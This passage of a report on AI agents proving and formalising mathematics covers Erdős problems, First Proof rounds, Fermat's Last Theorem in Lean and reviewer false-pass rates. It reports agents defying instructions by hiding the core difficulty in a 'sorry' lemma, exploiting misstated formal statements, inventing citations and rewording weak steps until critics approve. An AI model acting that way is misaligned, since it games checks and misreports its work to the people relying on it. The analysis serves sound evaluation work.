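The database needs some way to tell a promising sketch from a hopeless one, and Lean can't supply it, since an incomplete proof is simply incomplete. DeepMind used a cheaper language model as a judge. It compares seven sketches at a time and ranks them, with instructions to accept gaps that look routine and to mark down a sketch that leaves out the central idea. A statistical model turns these rankings into a strength λ for each sketch. In any comparison, the chance that a sketch comes first is its own λ divided by the total for all the sketches compared. The sketch's rating is then

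1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ,

on the scale that chess players know as Elo, so a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength.

Always picking the top-rated sketch would soon have every agent working on the same idea. The system instead takes the 64 best sketches and picks the one with the highest value of

q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1).

Here q is the sketch's rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is how often agents have started from it, and V is the total number of starts across all 64. If V is 400, a sketch with q = 0.9 and 39 starts scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. A sketch with q = 0.5 and only three starts scores 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so agents start from it next. The judge's mistakes can waste money, but they cannot get a false proof accepted, because Lean still checks the final file.

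Erdős problem 125 shows how the agent and AlphaProof work together. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is. The agent set the answer to "false" and wrote a proof sketch, and AlphaProof filled every gap except the main one. The agent judged that gap too big and split it into smaller lemmas about where a power of 3 comes close to a power of 4. AlphaProof then proved the rest.

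Such places leave gaps among the sums. Take 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121 and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so their sums reach at most 206, and no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The proof repeats this thinning at larger and larger scales until no positive share of the numbers is guaranteed to be sums.

### Nine Erdős problems and 44 OEIS conjectures

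In February 2026 DeepMind ran design D on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean for a public collection, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that it proved nine of them, or 2.5%, including two that had been open for 56 years. The nine statements come from seven entries in the catalogue, and two are variants of the problem listed there, so they don't amount to nine whole problems.

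The success rate was higher for the OEIS conjectures. Gemini, Google's language model, picked 500 from a pool of 2,649, choosing ones that looked interesting, not famous and suited to automatic proof. It translated them into Lean, and 492 still worked after a change of Lean version. The agent had to prove that each formal sequence began with the right numbers before it tried the conjecture. It ended with 44 proofs, 8.9% of the 492, that human reviewers accepted as correctly stated and new. The two rates are not comparable, because nobody selected the Erdős problems for tractability, although someone had managed to state each of them in Lean.

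Each successful Erdős proof cost a few hundred dollars in computing but, as with OpenAI's ten results, that figure excludes failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success. The true cost per success is probably higher, because failed attempts run to the limit.

### How much the coordination helped

DeepMind then compared different ways of organising agents on the same problems, which is roughly what neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had done for their runs. It gave designs A to D the nine Erdős statements that D had proved. Design A, which had no specialist and no shared database, also proved all nine.

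Design D cost between a fifth and a half as much as A on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on most of the others. When DeepMind ran D with a single agent, D did worse than the basic loop, which suggests that the database helps only when several agents use it at once. Further independent attempts in design A brought diminishing returns, as expected from copies of one model.

The choice of model made much more difference. DeepMind repeated design A with two smaller Gemini models, giving them 100 attempts per problem and a day to work, and neither solved any problems. AlphaProof alone didn't solve any either. So a strong model in a simple loop could solve problems that a weaker model could not, and the more elaborate organisation mostly affected the cost.

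The test probably favours D, because it used only problems that D had already solved and so excluded any that A would have solved but D missed. Checking for such problems would require running A on the other 344 statements.

### Where the search fails

To see why attempts failed, Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated sketches from a random sample. Often the agent had moved the entire difficulty into one lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, and marked it `sorry`, even though DeepMind had told it not to. In other cases, the agent had left a lemma unproved because it was supposedly a known result, but no such result existed. The agents had no tool for searching the literature. A reader of a prose proof might have accepted either move, but in Lean the missing proof was visible.

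Gaps in Mathlib also limit the search. Most successes are in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, which the library covers well. In other fields, the agent has to write the basic definitions before it can begin, and a mistake in those definitions will not trigger an error message. Even the 353 Erdős statements are a favourable sample in this respect, out of a full catalogue of more than 1,200 problems.

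Problems that need new theory are harder still. The loop makes progress by splitting a goal into smaller goals, which works if the agent can state them using existing concepts. When a proof needs a new concept, there is no obvious way to split the goal, and the checker's error messages don't help the agent invent the concept. The boundary is not sharp, though. In algebraic geometry, the agent solved two of the four open problems that DeepMind gave it, including one that had been open for about fifteen years.

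### Prose first, Lean second

The alternative is to search in prose and then translate whatever looks like a proof into Lean. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), a group centred on Peking University, use one agent for each stage, Rethlas for the prose and Archon for the Lean. They used the two agents to settle a question that D. D. Anderson asked in 2014.

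The question is about rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication, such as the integers. An *ideal* is a part of a ring that is closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring, such as the multiples of 6 in the integers. Anderson asked about Noetherian local rings, which have one largest ideal, written 𝔪. Elements in high powers of 𝔪 count as small. For a shrinking sequence of ideals, let I be the part common to all of them. A ring is *quasi-complete* if, for every such sequence and every k, some ideal in the sequence lies inside I + 𝔪ᵏ, so the sequence gets as close to I as you like. It is *weakly* quasi-complete if this holds whenever I is zero. Anderson asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete.

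In Rethlas, one part writes proofs and another criticises them, alternating until the critic has no objections. The writer can use mathematicians' techniques, such as working out a small example, looking for a counterexample or listing what several failed plans have in common. It can also search by meaning through a collection that held 13.6 million mathematical statements.

A search of the papers around Anderson's question gave Rethlas a simpler target. Setting everything in I equal to zero turns a ring into a smaller one, a *quotient*, in which the sequence shrinks to zero. So Rethlas only needed to find a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that isn't weakly quasi-complete. It drew up three plans. Two failed, but during the attempts the search engine found a theorem by Jensen about which rings can arise as completions of others. The theorem led to a fourth plan and a counterexample,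 so the answer to Anderson's question is no. The search took about 45 minutes.

Archon then spent about 80 hours turning the argument into some 19,000 lines of Lean. It does this *autoformalisation*, the translation of informal mathematics into formal mathematics by an AI system, in three phases. First, it splits the proof into files and states the definitions and lemmas, with the placeholder `sorry` wherever a proof is needed. Then it replaces the placeholders one by one, using Lean's errors as a guide, much as AlphaProof Nexus does. Finally, it checks that no placeholders or extra axioms remain and tidies the code.

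Archon uses separate agents to plan and to write Lean. In an earlier version, as failed attempts accumulated in the agent's context, it became more likely to give up on hard lemmas. Starting the planner with a fresh context each time mostly fixed this.

Archon spent much of the 80 hours on things the prose proof had left out. Jensen's theorem was not in Mathlib, so Archon had to prove it, along with results from five other papers. One construction, which the papers describe in a sentence, continues through infinitely many stages. Archon's first version made an unjustified assumption about the size of a set, so Archon had to rebuild that part of the project. Elsewhere, the published argument used a theory that Mathlib lacks, and Archon found a different argument. People downloaded paywalled papers but gave no mathematical help.

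Ju and colleagues estimate that an expert writing 150 to 250 lines a day would need several months to produce the code. They also call Archon's proofs verbose, so an expert might have needed fewer lines. Archon also formalised OpenAI's prose solutions to two of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had released as a test. It needed a one-sentence hint for one of them. The group skipped five other problems because Mathlib lacked the groundwork, so gaps in Mathlib limit this approach too, though at a later stage.

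### How far autoformalisation scales

Autoformalisation became much more ambitious during 2026. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, in three projects containing 44, 111 and 147 lemmas and theorems. In August, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,511 theorems in the final proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Fermat claimed it around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof supposes that a solution exists and builds a curve from its numbers. Wiles's work shows that the curve must correspond to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. By a theorem of Ribet, there must then be a second modular form, of a type that does not exist, so there is no solution. Kevin Buzzard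 has led a community effort to put the proof into Lean since 2024, and the plan for the first phase alone is 86 pages long.

The first attempts by Anthropic's agents failed. According to Anthropic, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The company then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps all the theorems in a *dependency graph*. Each theorem is a point in the graph, with an arrow to every theorem its proof uses, and following the arrows never leads back to the same theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is at the top. The graph showed the agents what still needed a proof, and they could search plain-language descriptions to avoid proving the same thing twice. Statements and proofs were in separate files, so one agent could use a theorem while another was still proving it.

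If someone puts a false statement in the graph, no agent can prove it, and the planned proofs of everything that depends on it fail. So before work on a statement began, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* also records that one agent estimated a few days for a lemma, but another noticed that its proof required Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. Other estimates were too long. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Mazur, and the agents finished it that evening.

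The run took eleven days, from 7 to 17 August, and used about six billion output tokens. It produced 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. Anthropic called the result the largest Lean proof ever constructed, but the later 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is probably larger.

People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and otherwise only suggested priorities. But the agents followed a published account of Wiles's proof, used Mathlib throughout and adapted 106 files from two human projects, one of them Buzzard's. They proved the deepest theorems only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. The code is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, although Buzzard considers it robust enough for others to build on.

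Axiom Math, a start-up, has taken on the Stacks Project, a collaborative online reference work on algebraic geometry. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), its system AxiomProver takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and develops a proof. Unlike a single theorem, a reference work provides definitions and lemmas for many later proofs. Having these in Lean could ease the shortage of formalized material that holds back searches outside the areas Mathlib covers well.

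The Fermat and Stacks projects both formalise known mathematics rather than solve open problems. The Fermat run is strong evidence that agents can formalise a very long argument when experts have already written it out, but much weaker evidence that they could find one themselves.

### Comparing the two ways of working

| Run | Task | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | Find new proofs in Lean | Up to 3,000 sessions per problem | A few hundred dollars per success |
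| Rethlas, Anderson's question | Find a new proof in prose | 45 minutes | Not reported |
| Archon, Anderson's question | Translate Rethlas's proof | 80 hours | About 70% of a week's quota on three $200-a-month subscriptions |
| Archon, two First Proof problems | Translate OpenAI's proofs | 30 and 50 hours | $750 and $1,200 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Translate a known proof | 11 days | Six billion output tokens |

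Anthropic did not give the cost of the Fermat run, which used its own model. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, the output would have cost $300,000.

An agent searching in prose can use theorems that have not yet been formalized in Lean. Rethlas could use Jensen's theorem as soon as it found it, whereas an agent writing Lean would have had to prove the theorem first or leave it as a gap. Prose also suits the early stage of research, when mathematicians do not yet know exactly what to prove. Ju and colleagues gave Rethlas a tentative conjecture from another field, and it proved a sharper version, dropped an unnecessary condition, and found a counterexample showing that another condition was needed. AlphaProof Nexus, by contrast, needs a fixed statement before the search starts.

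An advantage of the Lean search is that an agent learns of a false step at once, so it cannot spend a day building on a lemma that it only believes it has proved. Agents can also mix the two methods. Anthropic reports that Claude now often formalises parts of a new result while still looking for the rest, and uses those parts to test its ideas, as it would use a numerical experiment.

A proof found by a Lean search has no gaps in its logic, but it may prove the wrong thing. A swarm will use any proof of the formal statement that Lean accepts, and if the statement contains a mistake, exploiting it may well be the easiest way to get one. This happened with two of the Erdős problems, where the agent first found proofs that relied on an unintended reading of "density".

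A prose proof can have the right statement and still have a gap in its argument. Rethlas also answered a question about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, and its critic accepted the proof. At one key point, the proof cites a theorem from a survey article for a claim that the theorem, as stated, does not contain. The claim is true and appears in a book that Rethlas couldn't download, so the error was harmless this time. A full translation into Lean would have exposed it.

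Translating a proof into Lean removes such holes only if everything the proof relies on is translated too. Axiom Math lists a new result about card shuffling that AxiomProver verified in Lean "assuming existing literature", so an error in one of the assumed papers could still undermine it. The Fermat and Anderson proofs assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Even a complete translation verifies only the theorem, not the original written proof. Archon departed from its sources where Mathlib required it, so the argument Lean checked differs from the one in the original papers.

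Which method is cheaper depends mainly on how often the prose proofs are right. Answering Anderson's question took less than a hundredth of the time that formalising the answer did, so it makes sense to discard bad ideas while they are still in prose. But each wrong proof that reaches formalisation can waste days. If each attempt to formalise a proof costs $1,000, whether or not the proof is right, each verified theorem costs about $1,100 when nine in ten prose proofs are right and $10,000 when one in ten is.

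## How often unchecked machine proofs are right, and what review by other agents adds

Whether searching in prose is worthwhile depends on how often the prose proofs are right, and no single rate applies to every case. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately vague conjecture that some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will manage some research-level tasks with some rate of success. A success rate means little unless the tools, expense, supervision and tasks are specified. Several groups specified them in 2026, and their results range from zero to nine correct proofs in ten, depending on the system and the difficulty of the problems.

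### First Proof in February

Eleven mathematicians set up a test called First Proof because most existing tests used contest questions, which have little in common with research (*First Proof*, 2026). They took ten questions from their own work. Each had a proof of at most five pages that had never appeared in print or online, so a model could not have memorised it. The organisers published the questions with encrypted answers on 5 February 2026 and released the solutions on 14 February.

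They also tried publicly available models themselves. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced a confident proof of all ten problems, but only two were correct. One of those two may not be original, since a nearly identical proof already existed. For another problem, an archived web page contained a sketch of the proof, but the models still could not fill in the gaps.

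OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten answers had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more. In it, OpenAI also withdrew its proof of problem 2, which it had believed was correct until it saw the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also gives about five for OpenAI, and reports that a majority of assessors accepted six answers from Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind.

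OpenAI's count of five doesn't measure how often the model succeeds alone, because staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The withdrawn proof is probably the more useful result, because OpenAI had expert advice and a reputation to lose, and still announced a wrong proof as likely to be right.

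The organisers had planned no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the answers. Harvard FAS reports that they found some answers nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done on its own.

### Tighter rules and better scores

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, held in June, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had to use publicly available models and received the ten questions once, with 24 hours to answer and no further human input. The organisers published the logs, code and costs. Thirty specialists graded the answers, with two or three assigned to each, without knowing which system had written them.

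A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. If a proof had a real gap, referees could call the revision minor only if they were sure that a competent specialist could fix the gap without anyone checking the fix. So some proofs that passed were not strictly correct, but they met the standard journals use for proofs.

Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and the other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and organise its work. Of their 39 answers, five were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. Counting the first two groups as passes, 17 answers (44%) passed. At least five of the 22 failures were presented as only partial proofs. Excluding those five, half of the answers passed.

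The rate would probably have been higher for the small lemmas that mathematicians need every day. The organisers had tried the ten problems on several weaker models before choosing them, and none solved any. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, and an open problem may have no proof that short.

The October round allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative marks for wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores ran from −1 to 1. In the simplest case, with 1 for a correct proof, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, a system whose proof is right with probability q expects to score

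q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

It should therefore submit the proof only if q is above one half. Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted answers to only five problems, and three were correct. The table combines the two rounds. The October models come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| Round | System | Models used | Passed or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
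| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 |
| June | ProofCouncil | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro, with some Gemini and Claude | 6 of 9 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini models | 9 of 10 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 5 submitted |
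| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

Technical faults cost ProofCouncil one answer in June and disrupted the run of Momus, a harness from Princeton.

OpenAI's entry, which used no harness, improved from five correct answers to seven, while its cost fell from $117 to $36. Each round had only ten problems, and the problems were different each time, so a difference of two could easily be luck. The overall improvement is harder to attribute to luck. In February the public models the organisers tried solved two of ten problems, and First Proof (2026) announced that in October at least one system solved each problem. But Humanize, which spent about $2,000, made major errors in every answer, so a single error rate for all AI proofs would not be useful.

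### Where the proofs went wrong

The June referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, often saying it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claim. Errors there are easy to miss, because a reader who spot-checks a few pages will mostly see correct steps.

In an extreme example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was working on a problem by the geometer Larry Guth and cited a theorem that does not appear in the Guth paper it named. The supposed theorem was essentially equivalent to what the model had to prove, so it deduced the answer at once. All three referees noticed the false citation, but they were specialists in the field.

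Another of its errors was much harder to see. The problem asked whether an equation with random noise has at most one *invariant measure*, a probability distribution that stays the same as the solution evolves. The proof used a published result that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for every one. That difference was the difficulty that made the problem worth asking. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing the error.

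The most instructive failures came from a problem about coins. Several coins each land heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, however the weights are chosen, the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p.

This fails for some p. With p = 0.4 and three coins of equal weight, one head weighs only 1/3, so at least two coins must land heads. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

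The two mathematicians who contributed the problem suspect that the property holds for every p up to 1/3. They could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they think the full range may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both submitted arguments for the full range. Each argument used its own version of two lemmas, a comparison between weighted and equal coins and an estimate for equal coins. Both submissions attributed these lemmas to papers that did not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA version of the comparison. Even a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's comparison would imply a form of another open conjecture.

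ProofCouncil gave a more modest answer to this problem, and it passed. It proved the property for a few families of values, such as p = 1/k for whole numbers k, and showed that it fails for others.

### Lower rates on open problems

For open problems the best prose figures come from Google DeepMind. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on the 700 problems that the Erdős catalogue then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that its own verifier approved 212 of the answers. Human graders then reached a definite judgment on 200 of these:

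| Judgment | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 answers with valid proofs, 13 addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 proved something else, often something trivial, because the agent had chosen an unintended reading of a term or the listed statement was faulty. Another 12 of the 212 answers were ambiguous.

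Dividing 13 by 700 does not give a success rate for new proofs. Nine of the 13 problems already had a solution in the literature, and for five of those Aletheia's contribution was to find it. Nobody examined the 488 answers that the verifier had not approved, so some of them may be correct. Most of the people who did the first sorting were not specialists in the relevant areas, and Feng and colleagues accepted noisier judgments in exchange for speed.

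Even specialists can disagree about whether a proof is acceptable. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to Erdős problem 1051, which relied on "standard comparison theorems" for a key step. Four accepted the step and one did not, and they could not settle the disagreement by discussing it. The team published the proof from a different run instead.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested AI systems without graders. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős catalogue, picked from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each system had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with at most $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

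This test counts how many problems a system can solve, and it treats a correct argument that the agent failed to formalise as a failure, so it cannot show how reliable the same model's prose proofs would have been. It does suggest that correct proofs would be few. In 66 of the 68 attempts, Astra used up its budget without producing a proof that Lean accepted. The public models in February wrote a confident proof for each of ten problems. An agent that writes prose could well produce 68 proofs on a set like this, of which perhaps two or three would be right.

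The fixed list also addresses Terence Tao's complaint, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, that "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts at least came with a count of attempted problems, about 4,000.

Further attempts with larger budgets, which together cost over $220,000, brought Astra's total to five. One addition was Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every choice of members has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of members. Astra proved that the answer is no, because the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like.

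Astra settled problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. It settled most of these problems either consistently or not at all, so trying again made a difference to only a few.

### How agents review a proof

In a basic review, the program prompts a new agent to find the first step that does not follow, then passes any objection back to the agent that wrote the proof for repair. Aletheia and Rethlas alternate between writing and criticism in this way. AutoMath, the software behind *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), sends promising results through separate verification and audit stages. ProofCouncil uses a panel. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (Wang, 2026) describes three well-known chatbots that review and improve ChatGPT's answers.

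Repairing a proof after a critic rejects it is useful, but it makes the critic's eventual approval less informative. Suppose a critic wrongly passes a bad proof 2% of the time, and the writer changes the proof after each rejection without fixing the real error. If the readings are independent, the critic has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of passing the proof by the fiftieth version. This can happen without the writer intending it, if the writer keeps rewording a weak step until the objections stop. A reviewer that took no part in the repairs should therefore read the final version, and the record should show how many versions there were.

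Other reviewers try to refute the claim before they examine the argument. In the coin problem, a short program could have found the failure at p = 0.4 in a fraction of a second. Some checks need no computer. On Guth's problem, which compares the sizes of four-dimensional boxes, the Momus answer stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee saw they were false by scaling both boxes by a factor c. This multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither can hold at every size.

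A test of this kind can refute a statement but does not check the argument for it. The coin property may well be true for all p up to 1/3, in which case no computation would have found a counterexample to the final claim of the two failed proofs. The same program would have been more useful on the lemmas, at least one of which was false. It is therefore worth asking the reviewer to test every intermediate claim, especially those the writer supports only with a citation.

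The zeta run combined most of these methods. One of its referees still doubted the final theorem, which was sensible because the claim was surprising and no person had yet read it.

### How often a model passes a wrong proof

A reviewer can mistakenly reject a correct proof or pass a wrong one. Measuring how often it makes each mistake requires proofs that people have already graded. The share of wrong proofs that a reviewer passes is its *false-pass rate*. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) uses a suitable design. For every submission to a mathematics challenge, it reports the human evaluation alongside those of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, each with and without a special review pipeline.

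How well a model judges results also depends on the task it is given. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* used a language model to grade results on the October First Proof problems by comparing them with the published answers. The paper warns that these grades compare statements and are not reviews of proofs. Open problems have no published answers, so a model's accuracy at this easier task is weak evidence of how well it will referee proofs.

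The Aletheia figures give a rough estimate of the false-pass rate on open problems. The verifier approved 137 answers that human graders judged to be fundamentally flawed. If the other 488 problems all ended with wrong proofs that the verifier rejected, it passed 137 of 625 wrong proofs, or 22%. If some of the 488 ended with a correct proof or no proof, there were fewer wrong proofs and the rate was higher. So 22% is a minimum, apart from errors by the graders. It is a rate per problem, after any revisions by the agent, rather than per reading. The models are from December 2025, and newer ones are probably better at this. But Aletheia was a specialised system from a leading laboratory, so the estimate is a reasonable warning against assuming a rate of 1% or 2% without measuring it.

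### One reviewer, then two

When correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs a reviewer passes can be wrong even if it rejects nearly all the wrong ones. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a swarm produces 10,000 candidate proofs, of which 10 are correct, and a reviewer passes 95% of the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. On average, it passes 9.5 correct proofs and about 200 wrong ones, so only about 4.5% of the proofs it passes are correct.

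Now add another reviewer with the same two rates, and keep only the proofs that both pass.

| Review | Correct proofs kept | Wrong proofs kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| One reviewer | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| Two independent reviewers | 9.0 | 4.0 | 69% |
| Two reviewers with identical blind spots | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |

If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the second removes 98% of the wrong proofs that the first passed, and the share of passed proofs that are correct rises to about 69%. If the second reviewer makes all the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same 209 proofs and the share stays at 4.5%. In both cases, every proof that passes has two favourable reviews.

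In an intermediate case, if the new reviewer catches half of the wrong proofs that the other missed, about 100 remain, and the share of wrong proofs is about 8%. This is much closer to the bad case than to the good one, so even a moderate overlap in the errors the two reviewers miss removes most of the benefit.

The result depends just as heavily on how many of the candidates were correct. In a batch where half are correct, roughly as in First Proof, the same single reviewer would pass 4,750 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, so 98% of what it passed would be correct. A laboratory that tests its reviewer on exam-like problems and then uses it on open ones could therefore badly overestimate how many of the passed proofs are correct. With a false-pass rate of 22% instead of 2%, the reviewer in the original example would pass about 2,200 wrong proofs along with its 9.5 correct ones.

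### Why copies of one model miss the same errors

Agents that run on the same model were trained on the same texts. If the model tends to cite a theorem that does not exist, a copy that reviews the proof is likely to find the citation familiar. If the model tends to overlook a condition such as "almost every", its copies will tend to as well. Instructions to be sceptical can make an agent read more carefully, but they do not supply information missing from the model.

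In the June round of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness, which used the same model, gave passing proofs for the same five problems (1, 2, 6, 7 and 9). The harness wrote about 43 times as much text and cost about 41 times as much. Both failed on the coin problem, where they relied on the same two kinds of lemma with the same sort of false citation. Two agents like these could easily approve each other's proofs of that problem.

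Copies of a model are not always so alike. Bloom's first look at the repeated successes on the Erdős set suggested that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, as did its four proofs of problem 126. A model that can prove a result in several ways may also pick up different things each time it reviews a proof. But Astra could solve both of those problems, and review matters most on problems that the model can't solve, where its copies produce fewer distinct good ideas.

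ProofCouncil is the best evidence for mixing models. In both rounds it used models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. In June it solved two problems that neither ChatGPT 5.5 Pro nor the UCLA harness solved, and in October it beat GPT-6 Astra nine to seven. But it differed in other ways too, and spent about 27 times as much as OpenAI's entry in June and 52 times as much in October. Without a version restricted to OpenAI's models, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from mixing models. MerLean, which combined Astra with another OpenAI model, did worse than Astra alone, so extra agents don't guarantee better results.

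A different model is also not a completely independent reviewer, because companies train on much of the same mathematical literature and subtle errors are hard for everybody to catch. Even among the mathematicians who disagreed about problem 1051, who had only an ordinary education in common, four accepted a step that one considered inadequate.

It may help more to give reviewers different jobs. One agent could receive only the list of citations and the cited papers, and check whether each paper contains the claim attributed to it. This check would have exposed the theorem attributed to Guth, even if the agent ran on the same model that invented it, because the agent would not be relying on memory. Another could receive the statement of each lemma without its proof and look for counterexamples. A third could try to prove the hardest lemma from scratch. Although these agents share a model,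 they do not all depend on the same judgment about whether a paragraph is convincing.

A swarm's objections are also more useful than its approvals. If a reviewer reports a counterexample or a missing theorem, someone can check the report quickly, and it is useful however similar the reviewers are. Ten approvals from copies of one model contain nothing comparable to check.

Laboratories could measure how much reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving two reviewers the same 100 wrong proofs. Suppose each reviewer passes 20. If their mistakes were independent, both would pass about four of the same proofs, since 20% of 20% is 4%. If both pass the same 18, the second reviewer adds little, because it catches only two of the 20 wrong proofs that the first passed. First Proof has published its AI answers together with the referees' reports, which would suit a small experiment, but only with models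 that have not seen the reports.

Lean differs from these reviewers because familiar wording and confident citations have no effect on its kernel. The cost of using it depends on how many wrong proofs earlier reviewers have removed. If each attempt to formalise a proof costs $1,000, as assumed earlier, and succeeds exactly when the proof is right, sending all 10,000 candidates to Lean would cost $1 million for each correct theorem. After one reviewer the figure would be about $22,000, and after two independent reviewers about $1,400. If the two reviewers shared all their blind spots, it would still be about $22,000.

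## Checking that the formal statement says what was claimed

On 26 November 2026, an 18-year-old engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where people can set their own AI agents to work on tens of thousands of open problems. By the following Monday, the site listed 2,616 of them as solved, with Lean checking the submissions. According to *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* in Tom's Guide, many of these came from the OEIS, and the site has separate categories for proofs awaiting review, results that were already known and solutions to wrongly stated problems. Lean cannot sort submissions into these categories. The site's activity page includes cases where agents gave valid proofs for incorrectly formulated problems. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended one is called a *misformalisation*.

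### How a valid proof can miss its target

A common error in formal statements is a missing hypothesis. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A formal version that doesn't require the numbers to be positive is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An agent asked to prove or disprove it would quickly return a correct disproof that tells us nothing about the actual theorem.

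The version without "positive" covers more cases than the real theorem, so a proof of it would also have proved the real theorem. In general, a proof of the formal statement F proves the intended statement S if F implies S, while a disproof of F disproves S only if S implies F. F and S don't have to be equivalent, but an error that is harmless when F is proved can mean that disproving F doesn't disprove S.

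Unnecessary hypotheses cause the opposite problem by making F easier to prove. In the worst case, nothing satisfies all of them, so F is true whatever it concludes. For example, any theorem about even primes greater than 2 is true because there are no such numbers.

Definitions can also return unexpected values. Ordinary mathematics leaves 1/0 undefined, but a Lean function has to return something for every input, and Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0, and division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 7/2 is 3. Sometimes the author wants the remainder dropped. *h1* (2026), a paper on the theorem-proving system of that name, lists a proved conjecture about a sequence that starts with 4 and 16. The next term is (16² + 4 − 1)/4 − 1, which is 63 if the division drops the remainder and 63.75 if it doesn't.

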